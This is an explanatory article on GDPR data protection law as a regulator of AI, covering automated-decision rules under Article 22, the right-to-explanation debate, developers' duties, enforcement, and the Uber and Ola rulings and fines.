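# Data protection law as a regulator of AI, and how far it reaches the developers of models

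## What data protection law requires and whom it binds

Data protection law governs how organisations may collect, store and use information about people. In Europe its main text is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018. The regulation does not mention artificial intelligence. Its drafters wanted the protection to be "technologically neutral", so the same articles govern a paper filing system, a customer database and a neural network if they handle information about identifiable people. AI systems that score, sort or select people nearly always handle such information, so courts and privacy regulators were ruling on them before the EU had any statute on AI.

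The GDPR assigns duties based on the role someone plays in a particular use of data, not on the technology or their industry. Who is responsible for an AI system therefore depends on a few definitions.

### Controllers, processors and the missing developer

Personal data are "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", who is called the data subject. A name qualifies, and so does a location record or an online identifier, if someone could single a person out with it by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The law does not cover anonymous information. Processing means almost anything an organisation can do with data, from collecting them to erasing them.

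The controller is whoever "determines the purposes and means" of the processing, that is, decides why and how it happens. The controller bears most of the duties, including the duty to have a legal ground, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions. A payroll firm, for example, is a processor for the employer that hires it. Two organisations that make the decisions together are joint controllers, and the data subject may exercise rights against either. Whatever the contract says, a processor becomes a controller for any processing whose purposes and means it begins to determine itself.

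Article 4 of the GDPR defines 26 terms but does not define "developer". Recital 78, in the preamble, comes closest to addressing developers. It says that producers of products and services that process personal data "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account in their designs. Recitals help courts to interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. The GDPR therefore binds a company that trains a model only so far as the company is itself a controller or processor of personal data, and making a tool that other organisations use on people does not by itself make it one. The regulation also covers a controller or processor outside the EU if its processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU or to monitoring their behaviour there.

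### A loan application and three companies

Suppose a person applies online for a bank loan. A vendor sells the bank a score that predicts how likely the applicant is to repay. The vendor's system runs on a model that a developer trained. The bank's software refuses anyone whose score falls below a threshold.

Banks in many countries buy scores in this way. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes how SCHUFA, a private German company, gathers consumer data from financial firms and sells lenders a score for each person. Belgium and France have no such agencies, and banks there use their own data.

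The GDPR plainly binds the bank as a controller, because the bank chose to use the applicant's data to decide on a loan and chose the score and the threshold.

The law also binds the vendor, but the vendor's role depends on its business. If it keeps its own files on consumers and computes scores from them, it is a controller. If it only runs the bank's data through its software on the bank's instructions, it is a processor. A processor must keep the data secure, keep records and help the bank comply, but the bank still answers to the applicant. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a vendor that supplies only a score can still have made the decision about the loan.

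The developer's position is uncertain. If the training data included personal data, the developer was ordinarily a controller for the training and had duties towards the people in those data. But the applicant may not be one of them, and the refusal came later, from another company. The developer's duties in relation to the loan depend largely on how it supplies the model. If it runs the model on its own servers and the applicant's details pass through them, it is processing those details, most likely as a processor for the vendor or the bank. If it supplies the model as a file, it never handles the applicant's details. The GDPR could then bind it in relation to this loan only if the file itself contains personal data, or if the developer shares in deciding how the vendor uses the applicant's details, and the law is unsettled on both points.

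### Decisions by machine

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision counts as solely automated if no human has a meaningful part in it. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the loan applicant's case is close to the one the legislators had in mind.

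The decision need not involve profiling, which is the GDPR's term for using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's finances, health or behaviour. Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) gives the example of speeding fines, which involve profiling if the authorities monitor a driver's habits over time and base the amount of the fine on other factors, such as previous offences.

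The article makes exceptions for solely automated decisions that are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises with safeguards, or that have the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. These decisions may be based on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest, and with safeguards in either case.

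Lawyers have long disagreed about whether Article 22 forbids such decisions or only allows people to object to them. The distinction matters in practice because, as Djeffal (2020) explains in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, a controller runs a much smaller risk if the rule applies only when an individual invokes it, and may be tempted to gamble that few people will. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is made up of the national privacy regulators, treats the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not the data subject invokes it. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that the European Commission later tried to change that reading, and the Commission's Digital Omnibus package of November 2025 proposed amendments to the GDPR.

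### Information and access

Articles 13 to 15 set out what controllers must tell people about their data. A controller that collects data directly from the person, as the bank does with its application form, must provide the information required by Article 13 at that time. One that obtains the data elsewhere, as a scoring company usually does, must provide the information required by Article 14 within a month. Under Article 15, the applicant may ask at any time whether a controller holds data on them, obtain a copy, and learn where the data came from. The controller must normally answer within a month, free of charge, and may take two more months if requests are complex or numerous.

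Under the same clause in all three articles, the controller must disclose that automated decision-making exists and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with its significance and likely consequences for the person. The clause applies to decisions under Article 22 and "at least in those cases". An applicant whose case falls outside Article 22 therefore loses both the protection against the automated decision and the firmest basis for demanding to know how the score was produced. Recital 71 also includes a right to an explanation of the decision reached, but the legislators left those words out of Article 22 itself.

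### Risk assessment and design

Article 35 requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it begins processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to data subjects and set out measures to address those risks. Systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means is one of the cases that always require a DPIA, if decisions with legal or similarly significant effects are based on it. Unlike Article 22, this rule is not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank that has a loan officer weigh every score may fall outside Article 22 but must still carry out a DPIA.

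If the assessment shows a high risk that the controller cannot reduce, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before starting the processing. The regulator has eight weeks to respond, or fourteen in complex cases, and may use any of its powers, including a ban.

Article 25 requires data protection by design. The controller must build data protection principles, such as using no more data than necessary, into the processing, both when it chooses the means and while the processing runs. A bank that buys a score takes on this duty after the vendor and the developer have made most of the design choices. Djeffal would add Article 22 to the design duties. It requires "suitable measures" to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests, and he argues that a fixed list of rights cannot meet this requirement, so the organisation has to work out the effects of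 each system and design it accordingly. Even on this broad reading, the text places the duty on the controller.

The rest of the GDPR still applies where Article 22 does not. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022), a survey of the case law, describes French and Swedish cases in which courts and regulators found facial recognition systems in schools unlawful because they lacked a legal ground and were disproportionate, without examining Article 22. The Dutch regulator likewise relied on the general principle of fairness against a government system for detecting benefit fraud, because the system considered whether childcare benefit claimants had dual nationality.

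### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The restriction on automated decisions is older than the systems to which courts now apply it. Early German data protection laws did not contain it. It appeared in France, after the press revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link the state's records on each citizen through a single identifier. According to Djeffal, the government's bill would have barred fully automated decisions only in courts and public administration, and parliament extended the bar to private organisations. The final act of 1978 went further for judges and also ruled out computer systems that support a decision. The parliamentary report pointed to "crime coefficients" in the United States and worried about a flight from responsibility in the face of the computer, though this was mostly speculation about the future at the time.

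The European Commission took up the idea when it drafted a directive on data protection. In 1992 it warned that human decision-makers may attach too much weight to the "apparently objective and incontrovertible character" of a machine's result. Article 15 of the directive, adopted in 1995, gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects of them, such as creditworthiness. Article 12 added a right of access to "knowledge of the logic involved". A refused loan applicant today would rely on the successors to these two provisions.

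A directive binds the member states, which must write it into national law. They did so differently, with Belgium enacting a prohibition and Sweden a right to opt out. The GDPR, adopted on 27 April 2016, replaced these versions with one directly applicable text. It dropped the condition that the processing must evaluate personal aspects and added explicit consent as an exception. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to cover profiling-based decisions resting "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final compromise kept only "solely".

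The old rules produced very little litigation. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna found few cases worth noting:

- In 1998 France's highest court for civil and criminal cases held that Article 15 did not cover a computer comparison of physiotherapists' treatments and fees, which prosecutors had used in a criminal case, because the analysis did not set out to define anyone's personality.
- The French regulator found that the national system for university admissions breached the rule, and ordered universities to introduce meaningful human intervention.
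- In January 2018, four months before the GDPR took effect, the Italian regulator acted against a car-sharing company that set personalised rates from its customers' habits. The fine was €60,000, and Italy's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2021.

Cases became more frequent under the GDPR. By April 2022 the same survey drew on 19 court rulings and more than 50 regulatory decisions, opinions and guidance documents, many of them about credit scoring, gig work and education. The Court of Justice, whose interpretations bind all national courts, did not rule on the meaning of Article 22 until SCHUFA in December 2023.

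### Who enforces the rules

Every EU country has at least one supervisory authority, an independent public regulator for data protection. The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), the Italian Garante and the Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) are among the most active on AI. An authority can demand information, enter premises, order a company to change its processing or erase data, ban the processing and impose fines. The orders often matter more than the fines. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna report that when regulators found automated decision-making unlawful, they almost always ordered specific measures on top of any fine, such as halting a practice or deleting the data.

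The loan applicant can complain to a supervisory authority or sue the controller or processor directly in a national court. A complaint is free, and if the authority does not report on its progress within three months, the applicant can take the authority to court. The applicant can sue for compliance or for compensation, which covers distress as well as financial loss. A non-profit organisation may act on the applicant's behalf. When a national court is unsure what the GDPR means, it can refer the question to the Court of Justice, which interprets the law and sends the case back.

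The GDPR has a one-stop-shop for large technology companies, which process data in many EU countries. The authority of the country where the company has its main EU establishment leads the case and drafts the decision. The other authorities concerned then have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the EDPB, which can settle it with a binding decision. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each national authority may proceed against it on its own territory.

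The fines have two ceilings. Breaches of the basic principles, the rules on legal grounds, or the data subject's rights (including those in Articles 13 to 15 and 22) can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of Articles 25 to 39, which include the duties on design, impact assessment and prior consultation, the limit is half that, €10 million or 2%. In both cases the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. A bank with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks up to €400 million for ignoring an applicant's right of access and up to €200 million for skipping the DPIA. Ignoring a regulator's order carries the higher ceiling, whichever article the order enforces.

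### The AI Act as a separate law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 resembles product safety law more than data protection law. It addresses providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them, and it applies whether or not a system handles personal data. In the loan example, the vendor would be a provider and the bank a deployer. A developer whose model can serve many purposes has its own obligations under the act because it supplies the model, whether or not it processed the applicant's data. The GDPR still applies alongside the AI Act, so a bank using a product that complies with the act must still have a legal ground for processing the applicant's data and must still answer the applicant's requests.

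## Three views of what data protection law can do about AI

Lawyers, regulators and campaigners disagree about how much the GDPR can do about AI. Some think it already regulates AI, including the companies that train models, and only needs enforcing. Others think a law about the use of people's data is poorly suited to governing models, and developers should have their own duties, much as manufacturers do. A third group thinks the GDPR hinders AI and legislators should narrow it. The first two positions took shape between 2016 and 2018, when academics argued over whether the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of an automated decision.

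### The dispute over a right to explanation

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the dispute in 2016 with a short paper for a machine learning workshop. They wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to explanation, letting people ask why an algorithm had reached a decision about them. Newspapers and a British parliamentary committee repeated the claim, but the legal argument behind it was thin. *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (Selbst and Powles, 2017) recounts that the first version of the 2016 paper relied on Recital 71, which is not binding. A later version relied on Articles 13 and 14, but hardly explained how the right would work.

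Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that the GDPR contains no such right. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a particular decision. For a credit score, a general explanation would cover the types of data the system considers and what lenders use the score for. An explanation of the decision would identify which data counted in the applicant's case and how much weight each item had. A company can describe its system at any time, but it can explain a decision only after making it.

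Wachter and colleagues then looked for a duty to explain particular decisions and found none in the three places where it might be:

- Article 22 does not mention explanation, and they thought the omission was deliberate. The European Parliament's draft had put a right to explanation in the article itself, the Council's draft of 2014 moved it to the preamble, and the final text followed the Council.
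- Articles 13 and 14 apply around the time the controller obtains the data, when there is usually no decision to explain yet.
- Article 15 applies at any time, but it uses the same words as the other two. From the way courts and legislators had treated the similar right in the 1995 directive, they concluded that it covers only the general workings of the system.

That left what they called a "right to be informed". They also thought it would be wrong to fine companies for breaching a duty the law had never clearly stated. But they accepted that courts might one day read a right to explanation into the "suitable measures" that Article 22 requires.

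Selbst and Powles answered that a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" is a right to explanation, whatever one calls it. In their view, the information has to make sense to the data subject, who probably has no technical training, and be good enough for them to use their rights. A refused loan applicant, for example, should understand the decision well enough to tell whether they have a claim for discrimination. Selbst and Powles did not want the law to prescribe a format, such as a list of the main factors, because that could rule out complex models that companies can explain in some other way.

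They also rejected the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. Trained models are generally deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. Someone with a complete account of the model and the applicant's data could therefore work out why the applicant got a low score.

This is a good point about models, but it does not settle what a company must disclose, because neither side thought the GDPR requires a complete account. A bank could tell the applicant that the score depends on income, debts and payment history without saying which of these led to the refusal. Selbst and Powles thought that such a bare list is "not much of an explanation". The two sides disagreed about how much detail makes information "meaningful", a word the GDPR does not define.

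Other scholars also found more in the GDPR than Wachter and colleagues had. Malgieri and Comandé (2017), in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, were concerned that even the controller may not understand an algorithm that has learned from data. Kaminski (2019), in *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, agreed that a right to explanation exists, but thought the argument about it had distracted people from the GDPR's other rules on algorithms. The Court of Justice first addressed the question in its Dun & Bradstreet judgment of 2025. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, writes that the judgment "arguably confirmed" the right.

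### The case for enforcing the existing law

Those who think the GDPR already regulates AI argue that it applies regardless of the technology used, so models don't need a special rule. A developer that trains a model on personal data already needs a legal ground and must deal with people's objections, whether or not a bank later uses the model to refuse anyone a loan. On this view the law also protects people who have never dealt with the developer, such as someone whose old social media posts end up in the training data.

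EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* (2026), a position paper from a network of digital rights groups, opposes the separate clause for AI in the Digital Omnibus because companies and courts could take it to mean that training is lawful by default. Under the existing rules, a developer that trains a model without people's consent can rely on legitimate interest only if it passes a three-step test: it must have a legitimate interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. EDRi accepts that AI training can pass this test. It argues that the EDPB's December 2024 opinion on AI models already explained how the test applies to training, and that the existing rules are sufficient if authorities enforce them.

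The campaign group noyb, which brings data protection complaints against large technology companies, puts more weight on fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, and noyb argues that a company's commercial interests should not generally override that protection. On 21 October 2026, the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, approved a text that would generally allow companies to use personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, objects in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies* (2026) that governments would be handing people's data to AI companies for free.

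In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski argues that the GDPR combines individual rights with systemic rules that public authorities and companies apply together, and that algorithms need both. This responds to critics, who often say that the regulation relies too much on individuals to enforce it. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, Kaminski and Malgieri propose using the DPIA to connect the two. A controller would use the assessment to produce "multi-layered explanations" of its system, and the assessment would count as one of the safeguards that Article 22 requires. A bank would then have to think about how to explain its score before it refused anyone, whether or not an applicant asked.

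Supporters of this view concede several things. Selbst and Powles did not try to settle how often Article 22 applies, though they doubted that a token human check would be enough to avoid it. They also set aside whether companies can explain every model, but accepted that if companies cannot, some models may be unusable for decisions covered by Article 22 unless legislators change the law. EDRi would accept a few of the Omnibus amendments if legislators tightened them considerably.

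The enforcement record is harder for them to explain. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), only one European authority had reached a final decision about the period when generative AI first became available to the public, and a court in Rome annulled that decision and its €15 million fine against OpenAI in March 2026. According to the same article, regulators persuaded several developers to change their practices without fining them. This is some evidence that the law affects developers, but it does little to establish what the law requires of them.

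### The case for rules aimed at models

Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), argued that a right to explanation was probably the wrong remedy. They compared it with online consent. People click to accept privacy policies they cannot negotiate and rarely read, and companies treat the click as permission. Edwards and Veale expected explanations to be similarly ineffective, because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use them. They used the term "transparency fallacy" for the belief that explanations would put people in control.

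Edwards and Veale also described a technical problem. One common way to explain a complex model is to build a simpler one that imitates its behaviour for cases like the one in question. The simpler model captures the main patterns but loses the unusual cases. The people who ask for explanations are often those whose results look wrong to them, and they may well be unusual. A loan applicant with an irregular income could receive an explanation that is accurate for most borrowers but wrong for them. Edwards and Veale raised this as a concern and said there was no empirical research on whether it happens.

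Their broader objection was that the GDPR gives rights to individuals, while algorithms often harm groups. For example, one person who uses the right to erasure usually changes a model very little, because models learn from patterns across many people. If a model linked a pattern in fitness tracker data to a rare medical condition, many of the people who show the pattern would have to find each other and all request erasure to remove the link. They might have to reveal private information to organise.

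The right becomes weaker still if the developer sells the model. If a controller has made personal data public and later has to erase them, it must take reasonable steps to tell other controllers using the data. Edwards and Veale doubted that this rule covers a model sold in confidence, because the developer has arguably neither made the data public nor passed on a copy. Even if the rule applies, the seller only has to inform the buyer, and the person seeking erasure would probably have to send the buyer a new request.

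For these reasons, Edwards and Veale wanted to put less effort into individual rights and more into building better systems, with regulators and civil society groups able to inspect a system as a whole. They suggested certification, among other things. A certifier could check how a company designed its model or test how well the model performs, and the standards could differ between, say, housing and tax fraud. They also discussed a proposal by the American lawyer Andrew Tutt for an "FDA for algorithms", named after the US agency that approves medicines. The AI Act has since introduced similar duties.

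They also questioned whether data protection authorities should handle every problem that involves data. A driverless car that has to choose whom to hit processes personal data at some level, but few people would call that choice a privacy problem. Some machine learning systems use hardly any personal data, so they fall largely outside the GDPR.

Wachter and colleagues were also concerned that the law was weak, warning that vague wording could leave it "toothless". But they wanted legislators to write clearer rights and safeguards into the law, while Edwards and Veale doubted that better rights would help much.

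Edwards and Veale thought that DPIAs and data protection by design could do more than explanations, and they expected DPIAs to be required for almost every machine learning system that affects people. Their criticism is much stronger against individual rights than against the GDPR as a whole. But the duties they favoured fall on the controller and so may not reach the developer. They also worried that authorities were short of money and technical staff, that privacy seals had a poor record, and that companies would fill in forms without changing their systems.

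### The case for narrowing the law

The argument that data protection law reaches too far is as old as the dispute over the right to explanation. In January 2017, Nick Wallace published *EU's Right to Explanation: A Harmful Restriction on Artificial Intelligence*. At about the same time, the Royal Society made a related point about regulating machine learning in general, in a submission to a British parliamentary inquiry that Edwards and Veale quote. It said that machine learning algorithms are "just computer programs" and that most uses, such as running a warehouse or planning a trip, are uncontroversial. It thought that regulators who already know transport, medicine or finance should deal with the difficult uses. But it was arguing against new general rules for AI, and it said that users of machine learning should still obey the law and use data appropriately.

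More recently, the argument has been about Europe's economy. In his 2024 report on competitiveness, written at the Commission's request, Mario Draghi argued that EU limits on storing and processing data are costly to comply with and make it harder to assemble large datasets for training AI. National governments called for rules friendlier to innovation and small businesses. The Commission then proposed the Digital Omnibus, which it said would "optimise the application of the digital rulebook".

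Uncertainty is probably the best reason to change the law. Legitimate interest depends on the circumstances of each case, so a developer may have to pay for an expensive training run without knowing whether authorities will accept it. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that Meta held off training on public posts by its EU users for nearly a year while regulators worked out their position. The delay brought some protection, since Meta gave people clearer notices and better ways to object, and added technical safeguards. Someone who favours narrowing the law could still argue that people gain little from such delays because, as Edwards and Veale observed, one person's data rarely make much difference to a model.

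The reformers do not propose to abandon data protection. The Commission promised to maintain a "high level of protection", and the text the Council approved in October 2026 refers to people's existing right to object. According to noyb, that reference adds nothing, because the right would apply anyway.

Some critics of the proposal agree with much of its diagnosis. Berjon (2026), in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, accepts that European regulation has grown in complexity faster than in usefulness, and supports the Commission's plan to reduce consent banners. But he thinks most of the changes to the GDPR, including those for AI training, would create new uncertainty. Large companies can pay lawyers to deal with it, while small European competitors often cannot. He also cites the Commission's own estimate that all of its simplification packages together would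 save less than €12 billion a year in administrative costs, about 0.07% of the EU's GDP. This is a fair reply to anyone who promises large savings on paperwork, but the estimate does not count the value of products that companies postpone or never launch in Europe.

### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to seven questions, and the answers would affect the loan applicant and the three companies in different ways.

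- **What counts as a decision?** If a loan officer's brief look at the score takes the case outside Article 22, the applicant loses the rights on which supporters of the GDPR most rely.
- **Who makes the decision?** If only the bank does, the applicant has no claim under Article 22 against the vendor that produced the score. If the vendor can also be the decision-maker, there is less need for a separate law to reach it.
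- **What must the company explain?** A general description of the scoring system is cheap to provide and may be useless to the applicant. Reasons for the particular refusal are more useful, but harder to produce for a complex model and more likely to raise objections about trade secrets.
- **Who assesses the risks?** The GDPR gives this task to the controller, usually the bank here, although the developer may be the only company that knows how the model was trained.
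- **Is a trained model personal data?** If it is, the GDPR continues to apply when the developer sells the model. Edwards and Veale found the idea implausible at first sight, but noted that researchers had managed to recover individual records from trained models.
- **Does enforcement work?** EDRi's case for leaving the rules alone depends on authorities applying them to large developers. Edwards and Veale doubted in 2017 that authorities had the resources to do so.
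- **Should the text change?** Wachter and colleagues wanted amendments that would strengthen people's rights, and the Commission wants amendments that would make AI easier to develop. EDRi and noyb fear that reopening the text now would mainly help the companies that already hold the most data.

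## When a decision counts as solely automated

Article 22 applies when an organisation makes a decision about a person based solely on automated processing, and the decision affects that person legally or in a similarly significant way. Most of the litigation has been about the word "solely", because an organisation can easily change whether that condition is met. For example, a bank can have an employee sign off each loan refusal, though the refusals remain just as significant for the applicants.

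### Decisions and their effects

The GDPR does not define "decision". Refusing a loan is clearly one, but software often only sorts people for different treatment later. A tax office, for example, may use a program to pick out the returns that an official will check. The official decides how much tax is due, but by then the program has already determined who comes under scrutiny. In April 2024 the Dutch government asked the country's data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), how far Article 22 reaches and whether the automated handling of tax returns needed further legislation. The AP's *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) goes beyond those questions and explains the rule more broadly.

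A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for instance by ending a contract or denying a benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, and the main guidance on it is still the guidelines on Article 22 that the EU's privacy regulators adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018. The factors they list are whether a decision seriously affects a person's circumstances or choices, whether the effect lasts, and whether it excludes the person from something. Decisions about credit, jobs, education and health care usually qualify. Most targeted advertising does not, although it can in cases such as repeatedly showing adverts for expensive loans to people in financial difficulty.

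### Meaningful human involvement

Under the guidelines, a decision is not solely automated if a human reviews the system's recommendation and takes other factors into account before deciding. Zwenne (2022) quotes this passage in lecture slides and adds that the human's involvement must be more than symbolic. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies whatever the system produces, the decision is still solely automated.

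For the bank in the loan example, this means giving the loan officer the power to lend to someone whose score is below the threshold, not just putting the officer's name on the file. The officer's authority is weaker than it looks if approving such a loan requires a manager's signature but refusing it does not. The officer also has to see the application itself and know what the score measures and when it is likely to be wrong. An officer who sees only the number 412 and the word "refuse" has no other information to weigh against them.

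The controller has to be able to prove all this, because the GDPR makes controllers responsible for demonstrating compliance. The guidelines advise recording in the DPIA how much humans are involved and at what stage.

### The exceptions

A controller whose decisions are solely automated may still make them under one of the three exceptions: contract, law or explicit consent.

The guidelines allow a controller to use the contract exception only if no less intrusive method would work as well. They also say that a high volume of cases can make automation necessary. For example, an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to discard the unsuitable ones before anyone reads the rest.

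Article 40 of the Dutch GDPR implementation act is a general provision under the exception based on law. It allows automated decisions that are necessary for a legal obligation or a task in the public interest, unless they are based on profiling. A Dutch authority that wants to make automated decisions based on profiling therefore needs another legal basis, which is partly why the government asked about tax returns.

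Explicit consent is the least useful exception when the person depends on the organisation making the decision. Consent has to be freely given, and a driver who would lose access to a platform by refusing has little free choice. People can also withdraw consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must still provide a human reviewer, but it can do so after the decision and only when the person asks. This usually costs much less than having someone review every decision beforehand, because most people never ask. A controller that claims to involve a human in every decision avoids even this duty, so it matters a great deal whether the claim is true.

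### The Amsterdam judgments of 2023

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined such a claim in three judgments of 4 April 2023. Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps gig workers obtain their data, brought the cases for drivers who worked with Uber and the Indian-owned ride-hailing company Ola Cabs. Nearly all the drivers worked in Britain, which has since relaxed its own version of the rule.

Four drivers challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, describes the procedure as Uber presented it. Software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's findings. As presented, this procedure comes close to what the guidelines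 describe.

The lower courts had been inconsistent. A ruling of 24 February 2021, which Zwenne also lists, found that Uber had made automated decisions. In the four drivers' case, the first-instance court accepted that humans had reviewed the decisions, but the appeal court overturned its ruling on this point, as Fountain Court Chambers notes.

The appeal court held that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Its reasons mostly concerned missing evidence:

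- Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the decisions.
- It had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge they had. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling brought to Amsterdam* quotes the court on this point and places the reviewers in an office in Krakow.
- Nothing showed that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or heard their side.
- There were no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a set of case summaries.

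The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which the court thought made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. This test is practical because an interview leaves a record and gives the reviewer information that the software did not have. But it is also fairly easy to pass, since a company could telephone every driver for five minutes and then do what the software had recommended.

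The other two judgments were about access to data. Six drivers had asked Uber, and three had asked Ola, how their systems worked. The court held that the right to information about the logic involved applies only to solely automated decisions, so it first had to settle which of the companies' systems made them. According to the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, the court counted five processes:

- assigning rides
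- calculating prices
- rating drivers
- calculating fraud probability scores
- deactivating accounts after suspected fraud

The court considered Uber's fares together, though a single fare might not affect anyone significantly. It found that the pricing system, "taken as a whole, affects the drivers to a considerable extent", because it applies to every passenger and so determines what a driver can earn. The same reasoning could apply to other systems that make many small decisions about the same person, such as those that schedule shifts.

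The court ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data and profiles to set prices and allocate rides, and to hand over the performance tags it kept on drivers. WageIndicator reports that Uber had a month to comply or face a penalty. The court also ordered Ola to give information about its fraud probability score, its "earning profile" of each driver and its allocation of rides. Both companies argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets, but the court said this could not justify withholding everything. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, an annotation of the three judgments, that the companies had to name the factors they took into account and their relative weight at an aggregate level.

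Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the Article 15 right to decisions that are solely automated. The clause is ambiguous in Dutch, English and French, and in 2020 the Austrian regulator had granted a request for information about a system that was not fully automated. He points out that people also have an interest in an explanation when a human makes the final decision but an algorithm plays a crucial part.

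Uber said that it had "robust processes", including meaningful human review, and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020. In October 2023, Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working life, recorded a further ruling that Uber had failed to comply and owed €584,000 in penalty payments.

### The Dutch fine on Uber

A separate complaint from France led to a much larger sanction. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the case went to the Dutch regulator, the AP, under the one-stop-shop. The AP had already fined Uber twice over the same complaint: €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data to the United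 States.

In its third decision, dated 17 August 2026 and made public on 21 August, the AP fined Uber €824,990,000. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, describes it as the second-largest GDPR fine so far, after Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023.

The decision concerns events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, and the AP found that it permanently closed some of their accounts. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the AP treated all of these as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The decisions significantly affected drivers, who cannot earn anything through Uber without an account.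 The AP found that Uber had breached Article 22, and also Article 13 because it had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the breaches have ended, and Uber has appealed.

Uber disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It said the temporary suspensions were usually brief, which addresses how much they affected drivers, not whether a human took part. A court may therefore have to decide how long someone must be without work before the effect is significant. If it follows the reasoning of the 2023 judgments on fares, even short suspensions could have a significant effect, especially on a driver who goes through several.

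Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, saying that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out other years and everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* notes that the AP has not published a total.

The size of the fine has more to do with the size of the company. The AP calculated it as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, which it put at about €44.5 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the legal maximum of 4% would have been roughly €1.78 billion, so the fine is about 1.85% of turnover and 46% of the maximum. This is consistent with the EDPB's guidelines on fines, under which the calculation for a very serious breach starts at between 20% and 100% of the maximum and is then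 adjusted for aggravating and mitigating circumstances. It is not known how the AP weighed those circumstances or divided the amount between the two breaches. Neither the AP nor Uber had published the full decision when The Next Web reported on the case in August.

The fine makes it much more expensive to leave humans out of decisions altogether. The AP found that nobody had been involved, so the 2023 judgments are a better guide for companies that do employ reviewers.

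### How often reviewers disagree with the machine

Critics of Article 22 have long suspected that a company can escape it by hiring people to approve whatever the software recommends. The law covers decisions where reviewers approve the recommendation without examining the case, but it is harder to apply when they look at the file, have the power to disagree, and still nearly always follow the software.

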